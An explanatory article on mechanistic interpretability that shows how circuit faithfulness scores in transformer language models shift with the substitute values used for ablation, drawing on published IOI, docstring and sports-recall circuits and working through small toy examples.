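# How circuit faithfulness scores depend on the values given to the rest of the model

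## Circuits, faithfulness scores and the rest of the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. With language models, they usually study one narrow, reliable behaviour at a time, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they hold the rest of the network at substitute values, run the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is a faithfulness score, which depends on both the circuit and the substitute values. Zeros, averages and values from another prompt are all commonly used.

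### The transformer as a graph

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the start of a running total called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Layer after layer, the model's components read the stream and add output vectors of their own to it. Attention heads carry information between positions, so that a head working at the last word of a sentence can copy something from the position of an earlier name. MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) work on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream as a sum, which in slightly altered notation is

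r_i = r_(i−1) + attn_i + mlp_i

where attn_i and mlp_i are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer i add. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and from these into probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the total, a late component can read what an early one wrote, however many layers lie between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a set of "virtual weights" joining any pair of layers. It also shows that the heads within a layer work independently and add their outputs separately, so each head can count as its own unit. Researchers can then treat the model as a directed graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its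 output. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that its graph has about 32,000 edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Some graphs have a node for each neuron, and some have separate nodes for the same head at different token positions.

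A circuit C is a subset of these nodes and edges, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. The complement is everything in the model outside C, but experimenters often exempt some of it from the test. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that comes up throughout this subject, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) intervened only on attention heads and left all MLP blocks running normally.

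### Why the complement needs values

Cutting the circuit out and running it by itself would change the input to its components, because the rest of the model supplies part of the total that a component receives.

In an invented model, the stream carries a single number that starts at 1. Component A adds 2, and component D adds 3 on every prompt. Component B then outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 4, or 0 if the total falls short. In the full model, the total is 6 and B outputs 2. Suppose the proposed circuit is A and B. If D's output is set to 0, the total falls to 3, B outputs 0, and the circuit appears to reproduce none of the model's output. If D is instead held at 3, B outputs 2 and the same circuit appears to reproduce the output perfectly.

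Deleting D still means choosing a value for its output, because a deleted component adds zero. Wang and colleagues object to deletion because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a built-in offset.

Holding a component or connection at a substitute value, so that the model does not compute it from the current prompt, is freezing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the whole test in one line:

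F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every a ∉ C

Here M is the full model and x is the prompt. An activation a is the output of a node or the signal along an edge, and ã is its substitute value. The "do" comes from causal inference and marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a to ã regardless of what the model would have computed. The condition a ∉ C restricts the intervention to activations outside the circuit. F(x) is the output of the partly frozen model.

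During the test, the model recomputes the activations inside C from a residual stream that contains the frozen contributions. These activations can therefore differ from their normal values, and a head in the circuit may behave quite differently than it does in ordinary use.

The symbol ã does not fully specify the test. An experimenter also has to specify which values to substitute and whether they replace nodes, edges or particular token positions. This full rule is called the freezing policy. A result under one policy may not hold under another. For example, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives every removed edge its value from an altered prompt, and warns that its edge counts do not imply that the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

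### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads a sentence with two people in it, one of whom appears twice, and has to supply the other. One such prompt is:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The wrong one is "John", the subject. This is a clean prompt, and the model's computation on it is the clean run. Its corrupted counterpart fills the same template with three different names:

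"When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

Researchers call these ABC prompts. The grammar is the same and a name still fits at the end, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues generated their clean prompts from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

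In the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published, early heads detect that one name has occurred twice. A middle group of heads uses this information to direct the attention of later heads, called name mover heads, away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

### The scores

The IOI literature mostly scores a circuit by the percentage of logit difference recovered. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and the score compares the partly frozen model with the full one:

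100 × (F(x)_correct − F(x)_incorrect) / (M(x)_correct − M(x)_incorrect)

A circuit that scores 100% separates the two names by as much as the full model does, and one that scores below 0% favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit's separation was 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56, which gives a score of 87%.

Scores above 100% are possible too. GPT-2 small contains "negative name mover" heads that make the model less likely to predict the names they attend to, and a test that froze these heads could leave the circuit with a larger gap than the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 189 heads alone do better than the intact model.

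The faithfulness score depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences over all prompts, then divide the circuit's average by the full model's. If the percentages for each prompt are averaged instead, prompts on which the full model barely separates the names dominate the score. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 287.5%.

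The percentage takes a logit difference of zero as its bottom mark. The normalised score, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for a public benchmark of interpretability methods, measures the bottom mark instead:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is any measure of performance, often the average logit difference. m(M) is its value for the full model, m(C) is its value with the complement frozen, and m(∅) is its value with everything frozen (the empty circuit). A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model on m and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

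m(∅) depends on the freezing policy as well as the model, because freezing everything also requires substitute values. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they froze the whole model at average values, accuracy was roughly 33%, which is what guessing among three sports would give. When they froze it at values from a corrupted prompt, accuracy was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered with that sport.

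Suppose that the full model were always right and that a circuit were right 60% of the time under both policies. The circuit's normalised score would be 0.40 with the first floor and 0.60 with the second. In practice, m(C) also changes with the policy, so the score depends on changes in both m(C) and the floor.

The floor should therefore come from the same policy as the rest of the test. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compute a separate empty control for each kind of graph and each kind of substitute value. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) takes as its floor a run with every attention head and MLP neuron set to its average, but its circuit runs leave all attention heads, and all MLP neurons before layer 16, untouched. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, since the untouched parts may contribute to performance.

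Circuit-finding methods usually rank components, which yields a series of circuits from small to large. To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues plot the normalised score against the proportion of edges kept and report two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better and scores above 1 count in a method's favour. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best and scores above 1 count as error.

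A logit difference involves only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 49% on IOI, which leaves about half of its probability elsewhere, and a circuit could match the gap between the two names while getting the rest wrong. Conmy and colleagues instead compare complete output distributions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ_t p_M(t) log(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

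The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, where p_M(t) is the probability the full model gives to t and p_C(t) is the probability the partly frozen model gives to it. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can be computed without a right answer and, in this raw form, without m(∅), but p_C still depends on the freezing policy.

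Answer agreement is cruder and easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues fix a set of candidate answers for each prompt (for IOI, the two names), treat the one with the highest logit as the choice, and count how often the circuit makes the same choice as the full model, right or wrong. They count agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, because overall agreement can be high even if the circuit reproduces none of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 IOI test prompts, so a hypothetical circuit that always picked the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. The published circuit is fairly close to this case. With its complement set to average values, it has a normalised score of 0.956 and reproduces 15.2% of the errors.

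### Freezing the complement or freezing the circuit

All of these scores can also be used in a second experiment, in which the experimenter freezes the circuit and lets the complement run. This tests completeness, or necessity, which is whether the model can still produce the behaviour without the circuit. Faithfulness is tested by freezing the complement instead, to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model no longer responds to the prompt.

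Wang and colleagues explain why a circuit should be tested both on its own and by freezing it, using the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to give the answer. The first sub-circuit alone passes the faithfulness test perfectly, even though it is only half of what the model uses. Freezing it reveals that something is missing, because the second sub-circuit still produces the answer.

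Arora and colleagues put completeness on the same scale as faithfulness, with C̄ for the complement:

(m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness scores are better. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reverses this scale with a "kill" score, which is the performance lost by freezing the circuit divided by the performance lost by freezing every candidate component. Under the same freezing policy, the kill score equals 1 minus the completeness score.

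Real models contain spare components. When Wang and colleagues froze all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. So a small drop after freezing a set of heads is weak evidence that those heads did nothing.

The original definition of completeness was also stricter than the formula. Wang and colleagues required that freezing any subset of the circuit should leave the circuit and the full model performing about equally well. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full 26 heads, but it performed much worse than the model once they froze random subsets or whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model in those tests. But when they searched for the most damaging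 subsets one node at a time, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09 on the worst subset, or 87% of the original logit difference.

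## What each substitute value removes, keeps and adds

Researchers set ã to zero, an average, a value from another prompt, a random value or a constant found by optimisation. These substitutes remove different amounts of the frozen component's information, and some put new information in its place.

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows the differences. It has one component, s, inside the circuit and one, b, outside it. Its logit difference is

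y = 2(s + b)

On the clean prompt, s = 1 and b = 1.5, so y = 5. On the corrupted prompt, s = −1 and b = 0.5, so y = −1 and the model scores the wrong answer higher. The output of b is a constant 1.0 plus a varying part that is +0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one. To score the circuit, an experimenter runs the clean prompt, keeps s at 1, fixes b at a substitute value and compares the resulting y with 5.

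### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets

ã = 0

or a vector of zeros if the activation is a vector. In the example y falls to 2(1 + 0) = 2, a score of 40%. Zero removes both parts of b, the 0.5 that depends on the prompt and the 1.0 that does not.

Setting a node to zero removes any constant it always outputs, which can ruin a circuit's faithfulness score. Niels and Iván, who studied circuit metrics in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, describe a model in which one node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. If the circuit contains the working node and the +1 node, zeroing the −1 node makes the output completely wrong. Replacing the −1 node's value with its value from any other prompt would keep the output right, because that value is also −1.

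Zeroing a large set of components also does general damage, whatever those components do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) controls for this when testing whether a model needs a circuit. It compares the accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit with the accuracy lost by zeroing a random set of components outside it, with the same number of each type, and counts only the difference as evidence that the model needs the circuit.

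Mean ablation sets

ã = E[a(x′)], with x′ drawn from D

where a(x′) is the activation on prompt x′ and D is a stated set or distribution of prompts. The mean keeps whatever is constant across D and removes what varies. Over both prompts in the example, b has a mean of 1.0, which gives y = 4 and a score of 80%. Over the clean prompt alone its mean is 1.5, which gives y = 5 and a score of 100%. Nothing varies in a set of one prompt, so freezing b at that mean removes nothing.

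Wang and colleagues average over ABC prompts when they test their IOI circuit, because a mean over IOI prompts would keep the information that a name occurs twice, which the task depends on. A mean over ABC prompts removes that information but keeps other information, such as the fact that a given head is outputting a name. They also average within each sentence template, because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

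Other researchers use quite different sets. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) takes the mean over 500 random examples from the dataset under study. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* uses pairs of numbers that do not appear in the test and computes a separate mean for each token position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, pools every position of 96 IOI prompts into one mean, so the ablation also removes information about position. The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully specify the method unless the paper also describes D.

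A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. In the example, b is 1.5 or 0.5, but its mean is 1.0. This does no harm in a model that only adds, but a later component that responded only to values near 1.0 would be inactive on both prompts and active under mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but acknowledges a stricter standard, under which any value that an irrelevant node took during pretraining should be an acceptable substitute.

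### Resample ablation

Resample ablation takes the activation from another prompt, the donor:

ã = a(x′)

The experimenter can draw the donor at random from D, regardless of the prompt being tested, as in *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about a model's internals. The experimenter can also use the matched corrupted prompt as the donor, which freezes the complement at its values from the corrupted run. In the example, the corrupted value of b is 0.5, so y = 3 and the score is 60%.

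The constant part of b stays the same because the donor has it too. The varying part changes from +0.5 to −0.5. Replacing b with its mean over both prompts would remove the varying part and give y = 4. The donor lowers y further, to 3, because it also adds information about the corrupted prompt.

With a random donor, y is 5 half the time and 3 the other half. The average is 4, the same as under mean ablation, because this model is linear. The two methods still differ if the score is the squared error against the full model's output, averaged over runs. Mean ablation is always off by 1, which gives a score of 1, while random donors are off by 0 or 2, which gives a score of 2.

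Miller and colleagues describe a connection that appears to matter when it is zeroed but not when it is resampled. It is in a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The attention head uses this connection from the input only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling the connection changes nothing that the model uses, while zeroing it destroys the position information. Both results are correct, and an experimenter has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation for someone who takes that mechanism as given.

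A matched donor gives finer control over what varies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". A donor about the Louvre changes the landmark but keeps the language, and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum does the reverse. Components that deal only with language carry much the same information under the Louvre donor as under the original prompt, so replacing their values with the donor's barely tests whether they matter.

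In IOI, too, a donor that keeps the same two names in the same places but repeats the other one leaves the complement with correct information about which names are in the sentence, whereas an ABC donor changes all the names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a finished circuit, where the prompts should vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

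### Gaussian noise and optimal ablation

Some researchers corrupt activations with random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. In its original form this means adding noise to what is already there:

ã = a(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) added noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the residual stream. Only the tokens that name the subject of a fact received noise, and its standard deviation was three times that of ordinary token embeddings. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, this cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. The noise corrupts the run without changing the prompt, because the rest of the model computes its activations from the noisy embeddings. The researchers then restored clean activations in one place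 at a time to see which places brought the right answer back. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of noise at the same strength.

Adding noise keeps the original value in the sum. If an experimenter added noise ε directly to b, y would be 5 + 2ε. Its average would be 5, a score of 100%, however strong the noise. Real models are not linear, and strong noise does impair their performance, but the result depends heavily on the strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can recover the right completion with slightly less noise than the original experiments used.

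Noise may also disturb mechanisms that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement on IOI prompts. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise on the subject's second mention, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject's first mention. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced that second mention with the other name, the heads attended as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. An early head that helps detect repeated names even seemed to harm performance under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, though they call their evidence tentative.

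*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a different Gaussian method, which discards the original activation and draws a replacement:

ã = μ + σz, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

Here μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, which the researchers estimated for each dimension from the same 96 prompts. This method is closer to resampling than to adding noise, because ã contains nothing from the current prompt.

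Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed, uses the constant that does the least damage:

ã = a*, the value of c that minimises E[L(M(x | do(a = c)), M(x))], with x drawn from D

L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's, and Li and Janson use KL divergence for it. They have no closed formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When they freeze everything outside a circuit, they optimise many constants together, and the best values depend on which circuit they are testing.

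In the example, if D contains only the clean prompt, the best constant for b is 1.5 and the score is 100%. If D contains both prompts and L is squared error, the best constant is the mean, 1.0. Li and Janson point out that the mean is always the best constant under squared error when the output is a linear function of the activation. In a non-linear model, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

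### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a substitute value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the current prompt that later components would have used. Spoofing inserts other information, which may lead the model to process the prompt as if it were a different one. The inserted information may also conflict with information from the circuit's own components, leaving the model in a state that never occurred in training.

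Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, two labels and one component that tells the inputs apart. If that component's information were removed, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the correct output would be log 2, about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The component produces the inserted activation in normal use, so even realistic activations can cause spoofing.

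They also separate total from partial ablation. An ablation is total if the substitute ã is statistically independent of the prompt x, and partial if ã can depend on x. Zero, a mean over all of D, a random donor, a Gaussian replacement and an optimal constant are all total. Added noise is partial because the original activation is still in the sum. A matched corrupted prompt is also partial. For example, an ABC donor shares its template with the clean prompt, so its activations can carry information about that template. The separate mean that Wang and colleagues take for each template is partial for the same reason. This dependence on the prompt may be acceptable, since a substitute that matches the prompt in most respects is less likely to conflict with the rest of the model.

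Every total ablation removes everything the activation carried about x, so if one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. None can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant, because the expected loss of a random substitute is an average of the losses of constants. Li and Janson use this to estimate how much spoofing the other methods involve. They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss with random donors and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. Spoofing therefore caused at least 67.0% of the damage from mean ablation and at least 88.9% of the damage from zero ablation. The true shares could be higher, because a component that always signals something definite may have no neutral value, in which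 case even the best constant misleads the model. The figures are for single components, and Li and Janson cite them in arguing for optimal ablation.

In the example, if D consists of both prompts, the best constant under squared error is 1.0. On the clean prompt, deletion lowers y from 5 to 4. The corrupted value lowers y by 1 more than deletion does, because it carries information about the wrong prompt. Zero lowers y by 2 more than deletion does, even though it seems to carry no information. This is also spoofing by Li and Janson's definition, because b is near 1.0 on both prompts and the model's output relies on that.

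The division depends on D. If D contains only the clean prompt, the best constant is 1.5 and there is no deletion, because an activation that never varies carries no information about which prompt the model was given.

### How normalising changes the comparison

The scores so far are percentages. A normalised score also requires m(∅), the result with everything frozen, so we must also substitute a value for s. This value is 0 with zero ablation, −1 with the corrupted value, 0 with the mean over both prompts and 1 with the clean-prompt mean.

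| Substitute | Value of b | Circuit's y, m(C) | Percentage of 5 | Everything frozen, m(∅) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted-run value | 0.5 | 3 | 60% | −1 | 0.67 |
| Mean over both prompts | 1.0 | 4 | 80% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Clean-prompt mean | 1.5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | undefined (0/0) |

Before normalisation, the scores for the corrupted value and the mean over both prompts were 20 points apart. After normalisation, they are exactly the same. The score for zero is unchanged, so it is now further below the score for the corrupted value. The clean-prompt mean scored 100% before normalisation but has no normalised score, because the model with everything frozen already matches the full model.

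For this model the normalised score simplifies to

(s − s̃) / ((s − s̃) + (b − b̃))

which is the circuit's share of the total change when both components go from their substitute values to their clean ones. From corrupted to clean, s changes by 2 and b by 1, so the circuit's share is 2/3. Starting from the mean over both prompts halves each change and leaves the share the same. Starting from zero, s changes by 1 and b by 1.5, and the share is 0.40. Zhang and Nanda normalise their logit differences in this way, with the corrupted run as 0 and the clean run as 1.

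The mean and the corrupted value agree only because the model is linear, so there is no reason to expect them to agree in a transformer.

### Components that oppose the answer

Now suppose that b works against the right answer, with a value of −0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. s keeps its earlier values, so the full model's clean logit difference is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. Freezing b at zero removes its negative contribution and gives 2, a score of 200%. Freezing it at the corrupted value makes the contribution positive and gives 3, or 300%. The normalised score is 2.0 in both cases, but only because the corrupted values in this example are the clean ones with their signs reversed, which puts zero halfway between them.

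GPT-2 small has components like this in its negative name mover heads, which Wang and colleagues speculate may help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Something similar may affect the results in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages. On several languages, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" and zeroing the rest preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet zeroing the comparison set did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. According to the researchers, a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

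A score above 100% is at least a sign that something may be wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a worse case, in which a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones can seem to recover the full performance. They call this an unsolved problem. Suppose s in the example is split into two components that contribute 0.5 each on the clean prompt. Keeping one of them and setting everything else to zero gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full model's logit difference, so the score is 100%.

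KL divergence would penalise the 200% circuit but not necessarily the half-circuit, because with only two possible answers the same logit difference means the same probabilities. Freezing the circuit does not reveal the problem either. When the kept half is set to zero and everything else runs normally, y = 2(0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the half-circuit also gets a perfect completeness score.

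## How far a fixed circuit's score moves with the substitute value

In the two-component example, the score of an unchanged circuit ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the value given to the other component. Scores for circuits in trained models also vary with this value, sometimes enough that the same circuit looks like a convincing explanation under one value and a poor one under another.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-tested three circuits that other researchers had published. They listed six choices behind any such test: how finely to divide the model, whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths, which values to substitute, which token positions to include, whether to start from the clean run or the corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. One study substituted averages,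 three put corrupted-run values into a clean run, and three put clean-run values into a corrupted run.

The last two procedures differ in whether clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through edges outside it. It can if an experimenter restores clean values inside the circuit during a corrupted run, but freezing the rest of the model during a clean run blocks those routes.

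### Three published circuits

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit, using substitute values averaged over about seven ABC prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with a mean over 100 ABC prompts and then with activations from single ABC prompts. The circuit scored consistently lower with single prompts. The difference was statistically significant when they froze whole nodes (t-test, p = 0.00001) but not when they froze edges. The score also rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts.

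The lower scores with single donors and the rise with larger averages probably have the same cause, since a single donor is a mean over one prompt. If an activation has mean μ and variance σ² over ABC prompts, an average of n such activations has the same mean but a variance of σ²/n. Let f(ã) be the logit difference as a function of that one frozen activation. For small deviations from the mean,

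E[f(ã)] ≈ f(μ) + f″(μ)σ² / (2n)

In a linear model, f″ is 0 and n doesn't affect the average score, which is why random donors and the mean gave the same average in the earlier example. The IOI score changes with n, which suggests that GPT-2 small responds non-linearly to the frozen values and that departures from the mean tend to lower the logit difference. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many prompts are enough. If using a single donor lowered the score by 30 points compared with using a mean over a very large set, averaging seven prompts would lower it by about 4 points and averaging 100 by about 0.3.

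Scores also vary widely between prompts when the substitute value stays the same. With mean ablation, Miller and colleagues found interquartile ranges of up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely separates the two names. The circuit did better on prompts that mention the subject first than on those that mention the indirect object first. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

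The second circuit comes from Heimersheim and Janiak's study of a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks, which they tested on Python documentation. In one prompt, a function takes the arguments "file", "run" and "client", the documentation has described the first two, and the model should name "client" next. Heimersheim and Janiak froze nodes at donor values from functions with other argument names, and counted how often the right argument received the highest logit. Miller and colleagues froze edges instead, and found that the circuit did much better with averages than with donor values. They point out that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit considerably less if they had frozen edges at donor values, and more if they had frozen edges at averages.

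The largest change was in the sports circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had described in Pythia-2.8B. With donor values, the circuit never gave the right sport, but with averages it did far better. Each donor prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so the circuit has to outweigh frozen contributions that favour that sport. A circuit could therefore carry a good deal of information about the athlete and still score 0%. Miller and colleagues do not treat the result as a refutation, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to find where the model recalls the sport and had not claimed to have the full circuit.

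### Eight circuits under three kinds of value

Zhang and colleagues tested four IOI circuits and four docstring circuits, using averages, donors and optimal constants as substitute values. Wang and colleagues had found one of the IOI circuits by hand, and Heimersheim and Janiak had done the same for one of the docstring circuits. The other three for each task came from automated methods. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output distribution. EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on-off gate for each edge. The scores below are normalised so that 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average logit difference.

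| Task | Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI | ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring | Manual | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring | ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
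| Docstring | ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

All four IOI circuits score lower with donors than with averages, in line with the earlier result. The manual circuit falls from 0.956 to 0.644. The floor m(∅) also changes with the substitute value, but it should be close to zero with both averages and donors. The names in an ABC prompt are unrelated to those in the clean prompt, so a fully frozen model should favour neither candidate on average. Most of the fall must therefore come from the circuit's own run.

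Some circuits match the full model more closely with donors than with averages. The Edge Pruning circuits overshoot the full model by almost half with averages and match it almost exactly with donors. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits that scored at least 0.85 with donor values on a separate set of prompts. The high donor scores of these circuits are therefore weak evidence that donors suit them better.

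On the docstring task, the manual circuit scores higher than the 129-edge ACDC circuit with averages (1.017 to 0.729) and lower with donors (0.765 to 0.918). The 52-edge ACDC circuit also scores higher than the 129-edge circuit with averages (0.990) and lower with donors (0.866). The manual circuit is a set of heads and the ACDC circuits are sets of edges, which could contribute to the first reversal. It doesn't explain the second, because both ACDC circuits are sets of edges found by the same method.

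With optimal constants, the eight scores lie between 0.869 and 1.043, a much narrower range than with averages or donors. One possible explanation is that the constants remove most of the spoofing, so the scores measure each circuit more fairly. Another is that the constants, which are fitted separately for each circuit, may compensate for whatever that circuit lacks on average. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

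The manual IOI circuit scores slightly lower with optimal constants than with averages. The constants are optimal in that they minimise KL divergence, whereas the score measures a logit difference. The same constant was also used for every template and token position, while the IOI averages varied with both and so kept information that a single constant cannot.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

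Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They argue that an explanation of a model's answers should cover both, and that a circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails cannot help anyone diagnose the failure. They measure agreement separately on the model's successes and errors, and both figures also change with the substitute value. With averages, the manual IOI circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The figures are 91.2% and 40.6% with donors, and 100.0% and 10.0% with optimal constants. Agreement on errors is therefore highest with donors, even though they give the circuit its lowest faithfulness score.

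Most of this improvement comes from the circuit picking the wrong name more often in general. IOI has only two candidate answers, so a circuit that does this for any reason will match more of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to check this by pairing 805 of the model's 884 errors with prompts that the model got right by a similarly narrow margin, matched to within 0.1 logits. With donors, the circuit picked the wrong name on 40.0% of the paired errors, but also on 28.7% of the narrow successes. With averages, the figures were 14.8% and 5.1%.

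Subtracting the second percentage from the first shows how well a circuit distinguishes the model's errors from its near misses:

| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 14.8 − 5.1 = 9.7 | 40.0 − 28.7 = 11.3 | 10.2 − 1.6 = 8.6 |
| ACDC | 11.3 − 8.9 = 2.4 | 24.1 − 19.1 = 5.0 | 8.3 − 3.7 = 4.6 |
| EAP-IG | 42.4 − 18.1 = 24.3 | 51.8 − 26.6 = 25.2 | 45.8 − 7.7 = 38.1 |
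| Edge Pruning | 11.1 − 7.0 = 4.1 | 17.3 − 15.7 = 1.6 | 15.4 − 7.3 = 8.1 |

For the manual circuit, the difference stays near 10 points while raw agreement on errors ranges from about 10% to 40%. The EAP-IG circuit ranks first and the manual circuit second under all three kinds of value. The order of the other two circuits changes, but the gaps between them are a few points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

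The docstring model chooses among 14 candidates and gets 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong. On those prompts, a circuit agrees with the model only if it picks the same wrong argument, so random mistakes produce less agreement than they would with fewer candidates. With averages, the manual circuit's agreement with the model is 41.3 percentage points higher on prompts the model gets right than on prompts it gets wrong. With donors, the gap shrinks to 8.2 points, almost entirely because agreement on the prompts the model gets right falls from 77.1% to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit has the lowest faithfulness score of the four with averages, 0.651, but it reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors, while the manual circuit scores 1.017 and reproduces 35.8%.

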